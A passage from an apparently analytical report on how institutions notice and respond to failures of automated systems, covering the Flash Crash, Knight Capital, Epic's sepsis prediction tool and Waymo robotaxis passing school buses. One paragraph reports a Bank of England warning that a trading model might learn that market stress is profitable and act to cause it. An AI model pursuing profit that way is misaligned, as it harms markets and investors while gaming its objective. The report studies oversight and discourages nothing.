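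Kirilenko and colleagues had records that identified every account trading the E-mini, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, so their programs had not malfunctioned. But these firms and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so their usual trading could do little to absorb a sell order for 75,000.

In 2015 US authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by "spoofing", or placing large orders without intending them to go through. Aldrich and colleagues studied every order at millisecond intervals. They found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no effect on later prices, and thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but his plea did not settle whether he had caused the crash.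 Researchers can't rerun the afternoon without him to find out, and they don't have the code of the programs that were trading.

Aldrich and colleagues also questioned whether the five-second pause ended the crash. The public feed of completed trades had fallen behind and was showing increasingly old prices for the largest S&P 500 fund. Shortly after the pause, the feed began labelling late trades as late, which may have given buyers the confidence to return. The researchers called this finding preliminary, and according to the joint report, data delays were not the main cause of the crash. The pause probably helped, because prices turned almost as soon as it ended, but we can't tell from one episode how much.

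### Brakes in weeks, records in years

Regulators acted before they had an explanation for the crash. Less than two weeks afterwards, the SEC published proposed rules to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Exchanges began introducing the halts in June, just over six weeks after the crash, according to Schapiro. The joint report did not come out until 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. By the end of the year, the SEC had also approved a ban on stub quotes and consistent rules for cancelling trades.

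The new halts took effect only after a trade at an extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could halt trading in a share. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes their replacement, "limit up-limit down", which the SEC approved on 31 May 2012 and exchanges phased in from April 2013. It prevents trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5%, 10% or 20% either side for all but the cheapest shares, and doubles near the market's opening and close. If the price does not return inside the band within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

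Making trading activity easy to trace took much longer. In 2010 each exchange kept its own records, which were often incomplete, and the SEC could need days or weeks to identify a single trader. In July 2012 the SEC (2012) ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build a consolidated audit trail, a single record of every order, change, cancellation and trade in US-listed shares and share options. They had about nine months to submit a plan. Once the SEC approved it, exchanges would have one year to start reporting and most brokers would have two.

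The SEC did not approve the audit trail plan until 2016, and the system took about a decade to complete. Its running costs have since grown well beyond the original estimate (SEC, 2026). According to The National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, costs reached nearly $250 million a year before recent cuts, and the SEC has proposed taking over the system because its 29 co-owners found it hard to run.

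| Stage | Flash Crash |
|---|---|
| Authority given | Mostly during the decade before 2010 |
| Failure first appeared | 6 May 2010, and people noticed within minutes |
| First remedy | Five-second pause the same afternoon, single-share halts from June 2010 |
| Official explanation | 30 September 2010, still disputed |
| Responsibility | Spoofing charges in 2015, guilty plea in 2016, cause never settled |
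| Monitoring | Ordered in July 2012, complete about a decade later |
| System replaced by then? | Yes, traders had kept changing their programs throughout |

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite the response to the Flash Crash as a regulatory success. The table supports this view for circuit breakers, but much less for monitoring.

### Knight Capital loses $460 million

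Price bands protect the market as a whole, but a single firm can still ruin itself while prices stay within them. Knight Capital, a large US broker, incorrectly installed new code on the system that sent its orders to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, the code set off an old, defective function that Knight had left in place. The function could not detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. According to the SEC, it sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

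Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails identifying an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and hardly anyone read them, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* reports that the firm also had a risk-monitoring tool but had not connected it to its order system, so breaching a financial limit did not stop the trading.

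The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls that check the risk of orders before they reach an exchange. The SEC did not need to foresee the defective function to write a rule that could have contained it, but someone had to check that each firm's controls could actually stop an order. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million for breaking the rule, after the firm had lost almost forty times that amount.

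### A safeguard causes trouble in August 2015

An exchange-traded fund holds many different shares, and investors trade the fund itself like a single share. Its price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders who see a gap buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other, which requires reliable prices for both.

Fears about the Chinese economy drove prices down before US markets opened on Monday 24 August 2015. The E-mini fell 5%, the most its rules then allowed, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). When the market opened, safeguards against a rout prevented nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds from trading immediately on the New York Stock Exchange, as InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports. Traders struggled to value the funds, and fund prices plunged. The price bands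 introduced after the 2010 crash then triggered 1,278 trading halts, which interrupted the buying that would normally have closed the gap between the funds' prices and the value of their holdings.

More than a thousand of the halts, about 85% of the total by one estimate in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*, were in funds. Some funds traded far below the value of their assets. The delayed openings don't explain everything, because a fund that tracks companies listed on a different exchange, Nasdaq, was also extremely volatile.

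The bands may still have prevented a wider panic. Compliance Week's *Exchanges Join Forces to Harmonize Trading Halts* (2016) says they worked as intended, but that exchanges made matters worse by responding at different times and in different ways. About a year later, the exchanges were working on common procedures. The amended rules keep a halted security closed on every exchange until its main exchange reopens it.

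This may explain why some pauses helped and others did harm. The five-second pause in 2010 stopped E-mini trading for everyone at the same moment, then brought traders back together in an auction. The private pauses that afternoon and the scattered halts of 2015 removed some traders or prices while the rest of the market kept trading.

### Are such accidents normal?

The new kind of trouble that the safeguard caused is consistent with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argues that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex, in Perrow's sense, when its parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled when one event follows another so quickly,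 and with so little slack, that nobody can interrupt the sequence. Small faults that are harmless separately can then combine into a disaster. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

His theory also explains why good management may not be enough. Operators of a complex system need freedom to improvise when something puzzling happens, but tight coupling requires them to follow fixed procedures immediately, and an organisation cannot easily train people to do both. Extra safety devices can prevent known accidents, but they add connections that may cause unforeseen ones. The markets of 2010 fit his description well, because the crash came from the combination of a selling program, fast traders, and firms' automatic pauses, each of which worked roughly as intended.

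Researchers on high-reliability organisations, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, replied that some organisations run dangerous, complex systems for years with very few serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations. Staff there treated small errors as warnings, practised constantly, kept backups, and let whoever understood a problem take charge of it, regardless of rank. Perrow's defenders answered that an organisation can seem reliable because it has been lucky. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan described a long series of near misses with American nuclear weapons, which were reputed to be under excellent control.

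The Knight case partly supports the high-reliability researchers, because a firm that took small errors seriously would have read the emails before the market opened. Once trading began, however, good habits had little time to help. Unlike a carrier crew, which can wave off a landing, traders could not review thousands of orders a second. Perrow's theory suggests why a pause is still useful: it loosens the coupling and gives people time, though it doesn't make the system any simpler.

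Learning systems may soon test these safeguards. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also said that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, reported that many authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how firms use AI. These are warnings, not accounts of crashes that AI has caused. A trading halt would respond to a sudden fall whether a fixed rule or a learning system had caused it, but it would do little about a model that moved prices gradually and stayed within the price bands.

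### What a brake needs in order to work

A trading halt is a generic brake, a safeguard that responds to a sign of harm without identifying the cause. This weakens an important part of the pessimists' case. In the toy model of turnover, institutions never know every way the latest system can fail, but a brake can reduce the harm from failures they don't know about. It also stays fairly effective through turnover, because a price band works the same way after a firm replaces its trading program.

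Markets are unusually well suited to automatic halts, though. Prices give a public measure of trouble within a fraction of a second, a five-minute pause costs most investors little, and exchanges can cancel some of the worst trades afterwards. An aircraft cannot safely pause in flight, and no one can reverse a plane crash. When an AI system wrongly refuses benefits or misjudges patients, there may be no signal like a falling price to trigger a halt, so someone would have to discover the failure first.

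## Hospital software: does slow adoption give institutions time?

The best-documented American case of hospital software misjudging patients took about three years to discover. The software was designed to warn of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Sepsis plays a part in about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors miss many cases.

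Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The tool reads each patient's record several times an hour and produces a score from 0 to 100. A score above the hospital's chosen threshold triggers an alert. The tool had no autonomy, since doctors and nurses decided how to respond to alerts. But its history is relevant to the main reply to pessimists, that institutions such as hospitals adopt AI slowly enough to learn as they go.

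### A warning that came after the doctor's

Epic developed the tool from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic used penalised logistic regression, a long-established statistical method that gives each item in the record a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. The penalty discourages large weights, so the model is less likely to learn coincidences in the data.

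To calculate the weights, Epic needed to know which past patients had sepsis and when it began. It identified the patients from hospital bills and took the onset to be the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Karandeep Singh, who later helped test the tool, objected that it had therefore learned to predict which cases doctors recognised and when they recognised them, but a warning is most valuable for patients whose sepsis doctors overlook.

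Epic also used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at noon, the order raises the score at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at one o'clock. An evaluation against that definition would count the score as a correct prediction 45 minutes in advance, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

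### The tests at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis tool with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers used a standard measure, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not, which would be 50% if scores were random. They found 63%, compared with the 76–83% Epic had reported.

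The tool missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. In every 1,000 hospitalisations, about 66 involved sepsis, and the tool flagged only 22 of these. It also flagged about 159 that did not involve sepsis.

Of the septic patients it did flag, 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. Epic's spokesperson told TechTarget that staff might otherwise have missed these patients, and that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals have to do first. Finding these patients would be a real benefit, but staff would have had to respond to alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or about 38 for each patient found. At five minutes per alert, that is roughly three hours of work per patient, which might well be worth it for someone in danger, but people who see mostly false alarms tend to stop responding.

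In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined the timing of the scores in 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

| Scores counted | Chance of ranking a pair of patients correctly | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
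|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 87% | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 62% | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 47% | 20% | 5% |

So before doctors acted, the tool was no better than a coin toss. Leakage may not explain all the decline, because records also contain less information early in a stay. The researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but ignored doctors' orders. Its score fell from 60% to 51% between the second and third of these tests, while the Epic tool's fell from 62% to 47%. The shortage of early data could account for over half of the Epic tool's decline. The researchers offer the antibiotics input only as a hypothesis.

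Poor predictions also don't prove that the tool harmed patients. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reported that emergency patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the alerts. This comes from the hospital's own press release, but the study was a randomised trial. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so an alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion may still lead a pharmacist to act sooner.

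The fault was present from the start, but it was hard for ward staff to see. When the tool missed a case, they saw an ordinary case of sepsis, and when it alerted late, the alert seemed to confirm their own diagnosis. Hospitals had the scores and diagnoses in the same database and could have compared them in 2019, but nobody required them to. The tool needed no review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and hospitals had no central place to report its failures, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

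### A better version, with the old one still running

Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic made the algorithm less reliant on antibiotic orders and recommended training it on each hospital's own patients before use. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis that it said did not exist when it developed the first version (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

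The new version of the sepsis model is clearly better than the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. It ranked patients correctly 82–92% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 65–84% for the old version. The range was still 80–90% when the researchers excluded predictions made after a clinician had shown signs of suspecting sepsis. All four systems had trained the model on their own patients, so it may do worse in hospitals that haven't.

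False alarms remain a problem. Staff at these hospitals would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin in the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found that the new version ranked patients correctly 86% of the time over a whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time when each prediction was scored separately. Doctors receive separate alerts, so the lower figure may be closer to their experience.

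Hospitals that are slow to adopt software can also take years to remove it when it doesn't work. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan paper, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new version of its sepsis model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied the original in two Houston emergency departments, where it was still producing alerts in 2023. It caught 14.7% of cases within six hours, and its median warning time was zero minutes.

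| Stage | Epic Sepsis Model |
|---|---|
| Authority given | Advice only, from 2018 |
| Failure first appeared | From first use |
| Failure noticed | Michigan study published in June 2021 |
| Remedy | New version in 2022, over 100 organisations still on the old one in August 2025 |
| Responsibility | No known ruling on who answers for missed cases |
| System replaced by then? | In some hospitals, with both versions in use |

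### How hospitals check such tools now

Hospitals can find a tool's weaknesses before clinicians depend on it. The Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham ran the new version on 198,494 encounters in 2024, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians, before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version ranked patients correctly 89% of the time under the Sepsis-3 definition, but 75% of the time before a doctor had ordered a lactate test.

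In a national survey that Nong and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs* in 2025, about two-thirds of US hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients. One check is not enough, because patients and medical practice change. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* describes a University of Pennsylvania tool that predicts cancer patients' risk of death. A routine check found a problem with the tool long after doctors had begun relying on it.

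The concern that more complex models would present "insurmountable barriers" to this local testing looks too pessimistic so far for large academic hospitals. It was raised in an editorial on the 2021 study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic's new version combines many decision trees and is much harder to interpret than the old weighted sum, but hospitals could test it the same way, by comparing its scores with what happened to patients.

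US regulation is uneven. The FDA authorised a different tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, whose developers published an external test with a ranking score of 81% (*FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*). FDA guidance from 2022 treated software that raises a sepsis alarm as a medical device, yet the published tests of Epic's new version came from hospitals already using or considering it. Since January 2025, federal rules have required makers of certified health-record software to tell hospitals how their predictive tools were developed and tested, but in December 2025 the health department proposed dropping that requirement.

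### The argument that institutions hold AI back

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses the sepsis tool as evidence that AI spreads slowly in dangerous work. It distinguishes between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the spread of those products through society. A new method can appear suddenly, but people and organisations still have to change how they work, and they do that no faster than before. If so, premise 5 of the pessimists' argument is wrong for high-stakes work, because the institutions that are slow to learn are also slow to hand over authority.

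Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, insurance claims or child abuse. Most of these uses relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex methods were rare, and none of the listed uses involved transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this delay to safety, because it is hard to anticipate everything that might go wrong with a complex model. They also attribute it partly to regulation, including the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the EU AI Act, although most of that act's duties had not taken effect when their essay appeared.

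Their historical evidence comes from the economist Paul David's study of electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings around production lines, reorganise the work, and hire and train people differently, which they learned to do by experiment.

The history of electrification is good evidence about when a technology becomes profitable, but weaker evidence about when it becomes dangerous. Bad wiring in a factory could electrocute someone decades before the factory learned to use electricity profitably. Similarly, a hospital can rely on a faulty prediction long before AI makes it more efficient.

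The survey of 50 applications also measures how old the methods are, not how much organisations rely on them. An old method can do great damage if thousands of decisions depend on it. Epic's first version was a logistic regression, the kind of simple model that Narayanan and Kapoor found institutions prefer. They blame its failure on errors that are hard to catch in complex models, and say that the antibiotics input would not be available in real use. Kamran and colleagues' results suggest instead that the input was available, but only after the doctor had acted, so even a simple model can mislead a hospital if nobody checks when its data arrives.

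The tool spread quickly. It reached hundreds of hospitals within about three years, probably in part because they already used Epic's records system and did not have to buy and connect a separate product. The more complex second version was in 731 hospitals less than three years after its release. The case still supports the essay in one important respect, because hospitals were much slower to give the software authority than to install it. They used its scores to alert staff and left treatment decisions to people.

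Even so, staff can treat an alert as an instruction. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, who was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman when a sepsis flag appeared. The flag prompted the charge nurse to tell him to take the woman to a room immediately. A person approved the step, but the software initiated it and determined how quickly it happened.

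### The reply that the boldest users set the pace

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, answered that this evidence comes from the most cautious adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* contrasts a sepsis tool of the 2010s, which required meetings, a contract, technicians and staff training, with a chatbot, which a doctor can open without any of these and without telling anyone.

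The post cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A San Francisco-area doctor who co-wrote the post says that he and a growing number of colleagues type in a treatment plan and ask the model what they have missed. The post also cites a study in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week.

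Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated part of this reply. They point out that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project responds that hours are a poor measure of importance. It mentions the suspicion, which the government denied, that officials had used a chatbot to work out the tariffs the US announced in April 2025. Working them out that way would have taken only one session. The AI Futures Project seems right about consequences, because a doctor might spend two minutes a day asking about drug doses and still depend on the answers. But brief use also leaves more of the work, and more chances to catch an error, with the doctor.

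The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories build the newest models, know how to use them and face few rules on internal use, so the barriers that slow a hospital hardly apply. If AI then speeds up AI research, as the group expects, models could improve greatly before hospitals finish evaluating the previous ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that faster progress in methods would not by itself speed up adoption across the economy. That is plausible for hospitals, but their slow adoption would not protect against an accident inside a laboratory.

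### What doctors use chatbots for

Other surveys suggest that the 76% figure is too high as a general estimate, at least for that period. When Blease and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 British general practitioners in early 2024, 20% said they had used generative AI in clinical practice. Of those who said how they used it, 29% used it to write notes after appointments and 28% to suggest possible diagnoses. An American Medical Association survey found that 66% of US doctors used some form of AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier, but that figure includes software their employers had bought, and much of the use was for paperwork.

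The range from 20% to 76% is not surprising, because the surveys covered different doctors and used different questions, and "used" can mean once or every morning. Models have improved in the two years since the surveys, so current use is probably higher. The surveys all show that doctors took up chatbots far faster than hospitals normally approve a clinical tool, which supports the AI Futures Project's argument. A fifth of the British doctors had already used ChatGPT or a similar tool at work when ChatGPT was little more than a year old.

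However, nearly all this use is for advice. A doctor who asks a chatbot for possible diagnoses still chooses the tests and signs the prescription, so the chatbot has no autonomy as defined here. The surveys do not show that doctors have delegated decisions to it. Advice becomes closer to delegation if doctors stop checking it, as the physicians who signed insurance denials in 1.2 seconds each appear to have done. Doctors may also lose some of the skill needed to check. But a profession can consult AI widely for years without giving it authority to treat anyone, so fast adoption of chatbots is only indirect evidence for premise 1.

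### Which uses the brake reaches

Whether an institution has approved a system is separate from whether the system may act alone, and the two sides in this dispute mostly draw their evidence from systems with different combinations of approval and autonomy.

| | AI gives advice | AI acts without approval of each step |
|---|---|---|
| Institution approved it | Epic's sepsis alerts | A trading firm's order system |
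| Individual adopted it | A doctor asking a chatbot about a diagnosis | An employee giving an AI agent access to a work account |

Slow adoption protects people best where an institution must approve a system before the system can act. A hospital would need contracts, insurance and probably FDA authorisation before software could prescribe antibiotics by itself, and each step gives somebody a chance to ask for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that slow adoption gives institutions time is persuasive for this kind of deployment, but trading firms handed authority to software quickly when it was profitable and the rules allowed it.

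Slow adoption is less of a safeguard when an institution gets advice software from a supplier it already uses. Epic's customers chose whether to turn on its sepsis tool, but many turned it on without the test that would have exposed the problem. Delay helps only if someone uses the time to investigate. In the three years between the tool's release and the Michigan paper, most hospitals that had it used it without testing it.

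Slow hospital approval does almost nothing to delay doctors' informal use of chatbots. Informal use is also harder to learn from, because a hospital that hasn't approved a chatbot usually has no record of what its doctors asked or what the model answered. Mass General Brigham could compare Epic's scores with the outcomes of almost 200,000 encounters, but it could not do the same for advice that doctors got on their own phones. The developer may also replace the model without the hospital knowing. A careful approval process can increase informal use if doctors get tired of waiting and turn to a public chatbot. A hospital that quickly approved a chatbot for limited purposes and kept the logs would give AI a little more influence over decisions, but it would have the records it needs to find the model's mistakes.

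## Robotaxis: Waymo's safety record and the school bus failures

Hospitals left treatment decisions to doctors, but a robotaxi company has to let its software make the decisions for the whole drive. Tesla's driver assistance still requires a person to supervise it, whereas a Waymo taxi has nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo (2026) reported that its cars were covering more than 4 million miles a week by June 2026.

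Waymo has strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. But for months, some of its cars drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, and they kept doing it after the company said it had fixed the problem.

### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its figures imply that they were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 or so expected for human drivers covering the same distance in the same places. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

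To estimate how often human drivers would have crashed, Waymo's researchers used police crash records and traffic volumes from the counties where the company operates. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense areas. They also counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, two vehicles have crashed in 200 miles, the same rate as one Waymo car that crashes after 100 miles. Counting the collision as one crash in 200 miles would make the human drivers look twice as safe.

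Police never hear about many minor crashes. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. Waymo made no such adjustment for serious injuries, so that comparison, if anything, favours human drivers.

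The 95% figure is imprecise because it is based on only about three crashes. By the usual formula for rare events, that count is consistent with a true reduction of 85% to 99%. Waymo also marks a crash's severity as unknown if it cannot get the police report in time. If three of those crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90%.

Waymo's own staff did the analysis, which is a reason for caution. They published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently with data from 56.7 million miles, but the reviewers did not examine the later updates. Outsiders can check the arithmetic because the crash counts come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and Waymo publishes its mileage. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions independent analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter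 Understanding AI that support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer.

It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare Waymo's cars with. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars with few safety features. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It helped the reinsurer Swiss Re compare its cars with human-driven cars from the 2018–2021 model years. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims, so Waymo's use of newer vehicles probably explains little of the difference.

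The comparison does not cover freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in 2025. It also does not cover driving in snow, which is rare in the five areas it includes (Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta). It has no separate figure for deaths because Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to calculate a meaningful one.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose crashes of a given type happen independently, at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is e⁻ʳⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, a rate is implausible if it would produce a crash-free record less than 5% of the time. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the highest plausible rate after *n* miles without such a crash is about 3/*n*.

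Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 21.1 million miles in Austin or 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, so Waymo's table gives a 100% reduction for both cities. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.14 crashes per million miles for Austin, where the human rate is 0.17, and 0.35 for Atlanta, where the human rate is 0.22. The Austin record is therefore just long enough to show that Waymo is safer there on this measure, but the Atlanta record is too short.

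In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND applied the same reasoning to deaths. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

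Waymo has now driven almost that far, but in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. Counting that death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, even though the Waymo was not at fault. Analysts could count only the deaths that driverless cars cause, but then they would have to do the same for human drivers.

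RAND's calculation also assumes that the same system drives every mile, while Waymo's comparison pools all its software releases. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet takes about 16 months to drive 275 million miles. The release that led to the school bus recall lasted about eleven weeks before Waymo began replacing it, during which the fleet drove at most 22 million miles. Zero deaths over that distance would not rule out a release being about twelve times as deadly as human drivers. Pooling is reasonable if successive releases behave mostly alike, and Waymo's consistent results suggest that they do. But a fault that one release introduces will barely change the pooled record.

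### How the cars came to pass school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had slowed or stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on. The fault came from an interaction between the old feature and the new prediction method, of the kind Perrow's theory of accidents describes.

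Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses to get out of their way, a reason hardly any human drivers have. But many people pass school buses illegally for other reasons, and Austin's school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses to record them, according to School Transportation News. The cameras also recorded Waymo's cars, which made the violations easy to catch.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. Its own monitoring detected the earliest event it attributes to the fault, on 22 September. That month a television station in Atlanta broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, close to children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that media coverage prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on the whole fleet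 between 5 and 17 November.

The fix did not reassure the school district. In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Some of the cars in those five violations may not have had the new software yet, but the district said that a twentieth violation, recorded by 1 December, happened after the fix.

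The district also asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and CBS News reports that Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what should make a company stop operating when there is proof that its software is breaking traffic law, and points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars. The refusal is hard to defend by arguing that Waymo's cars are safer on average. Even if a pause had shifted a million miles of Austin driving to humans, the expected increase in serious-injury crashes would have been 0.17, based on Waymo's own benchmark.

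On 24 November, a week after Waymo had finished installing the fix, Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defect investigations, was still asking the company whether one existed (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). She also asked whether Waymo had paused as the district requested and whether it would file a recall. Waymo filed one for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Every car already had the new software, so the recall did not change how they drove, but it put the defect and the claimed remedy on public record.

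Waymo's explanation may not cover all the cases. The company linked 12 citations to its August release, but Austin alone had recorded more than that. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May. Any that happened before the release on 20 August must have had another cause.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

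Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car on East Oltorf Street in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. Three human drivers then passed the bus in another lane. The car contacted remote assistance, whose staff give driverless cars information or advice, and displayed the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver passed while the car waited. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The driver behind did the same. These are preliminary findings from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). There was no crash, and in March the NTSB was still investigating the cause.

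The arrangement met this report's definition of human oversight, because a correct answer would have kept the car where it was. In this case oversight made things worse, because the software had stopped the car and referred the right question to a person, who answered it wrongly. Afterwards, in April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, updated its regulations. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists new standards for remote staff, but these do not apply in Texas.

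Waymo's November fix addressed the August fault, which involved what a car did when it calculated that it was blocking a bus. Even a complete repair of that fault would not have prevented the January violation, which had a different cause. Engineers would reasonably treat these as separate failure modes, but to a parent they would be the same failure, and traffic law requires drivers to stop in both cases.

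### Did the recall work?

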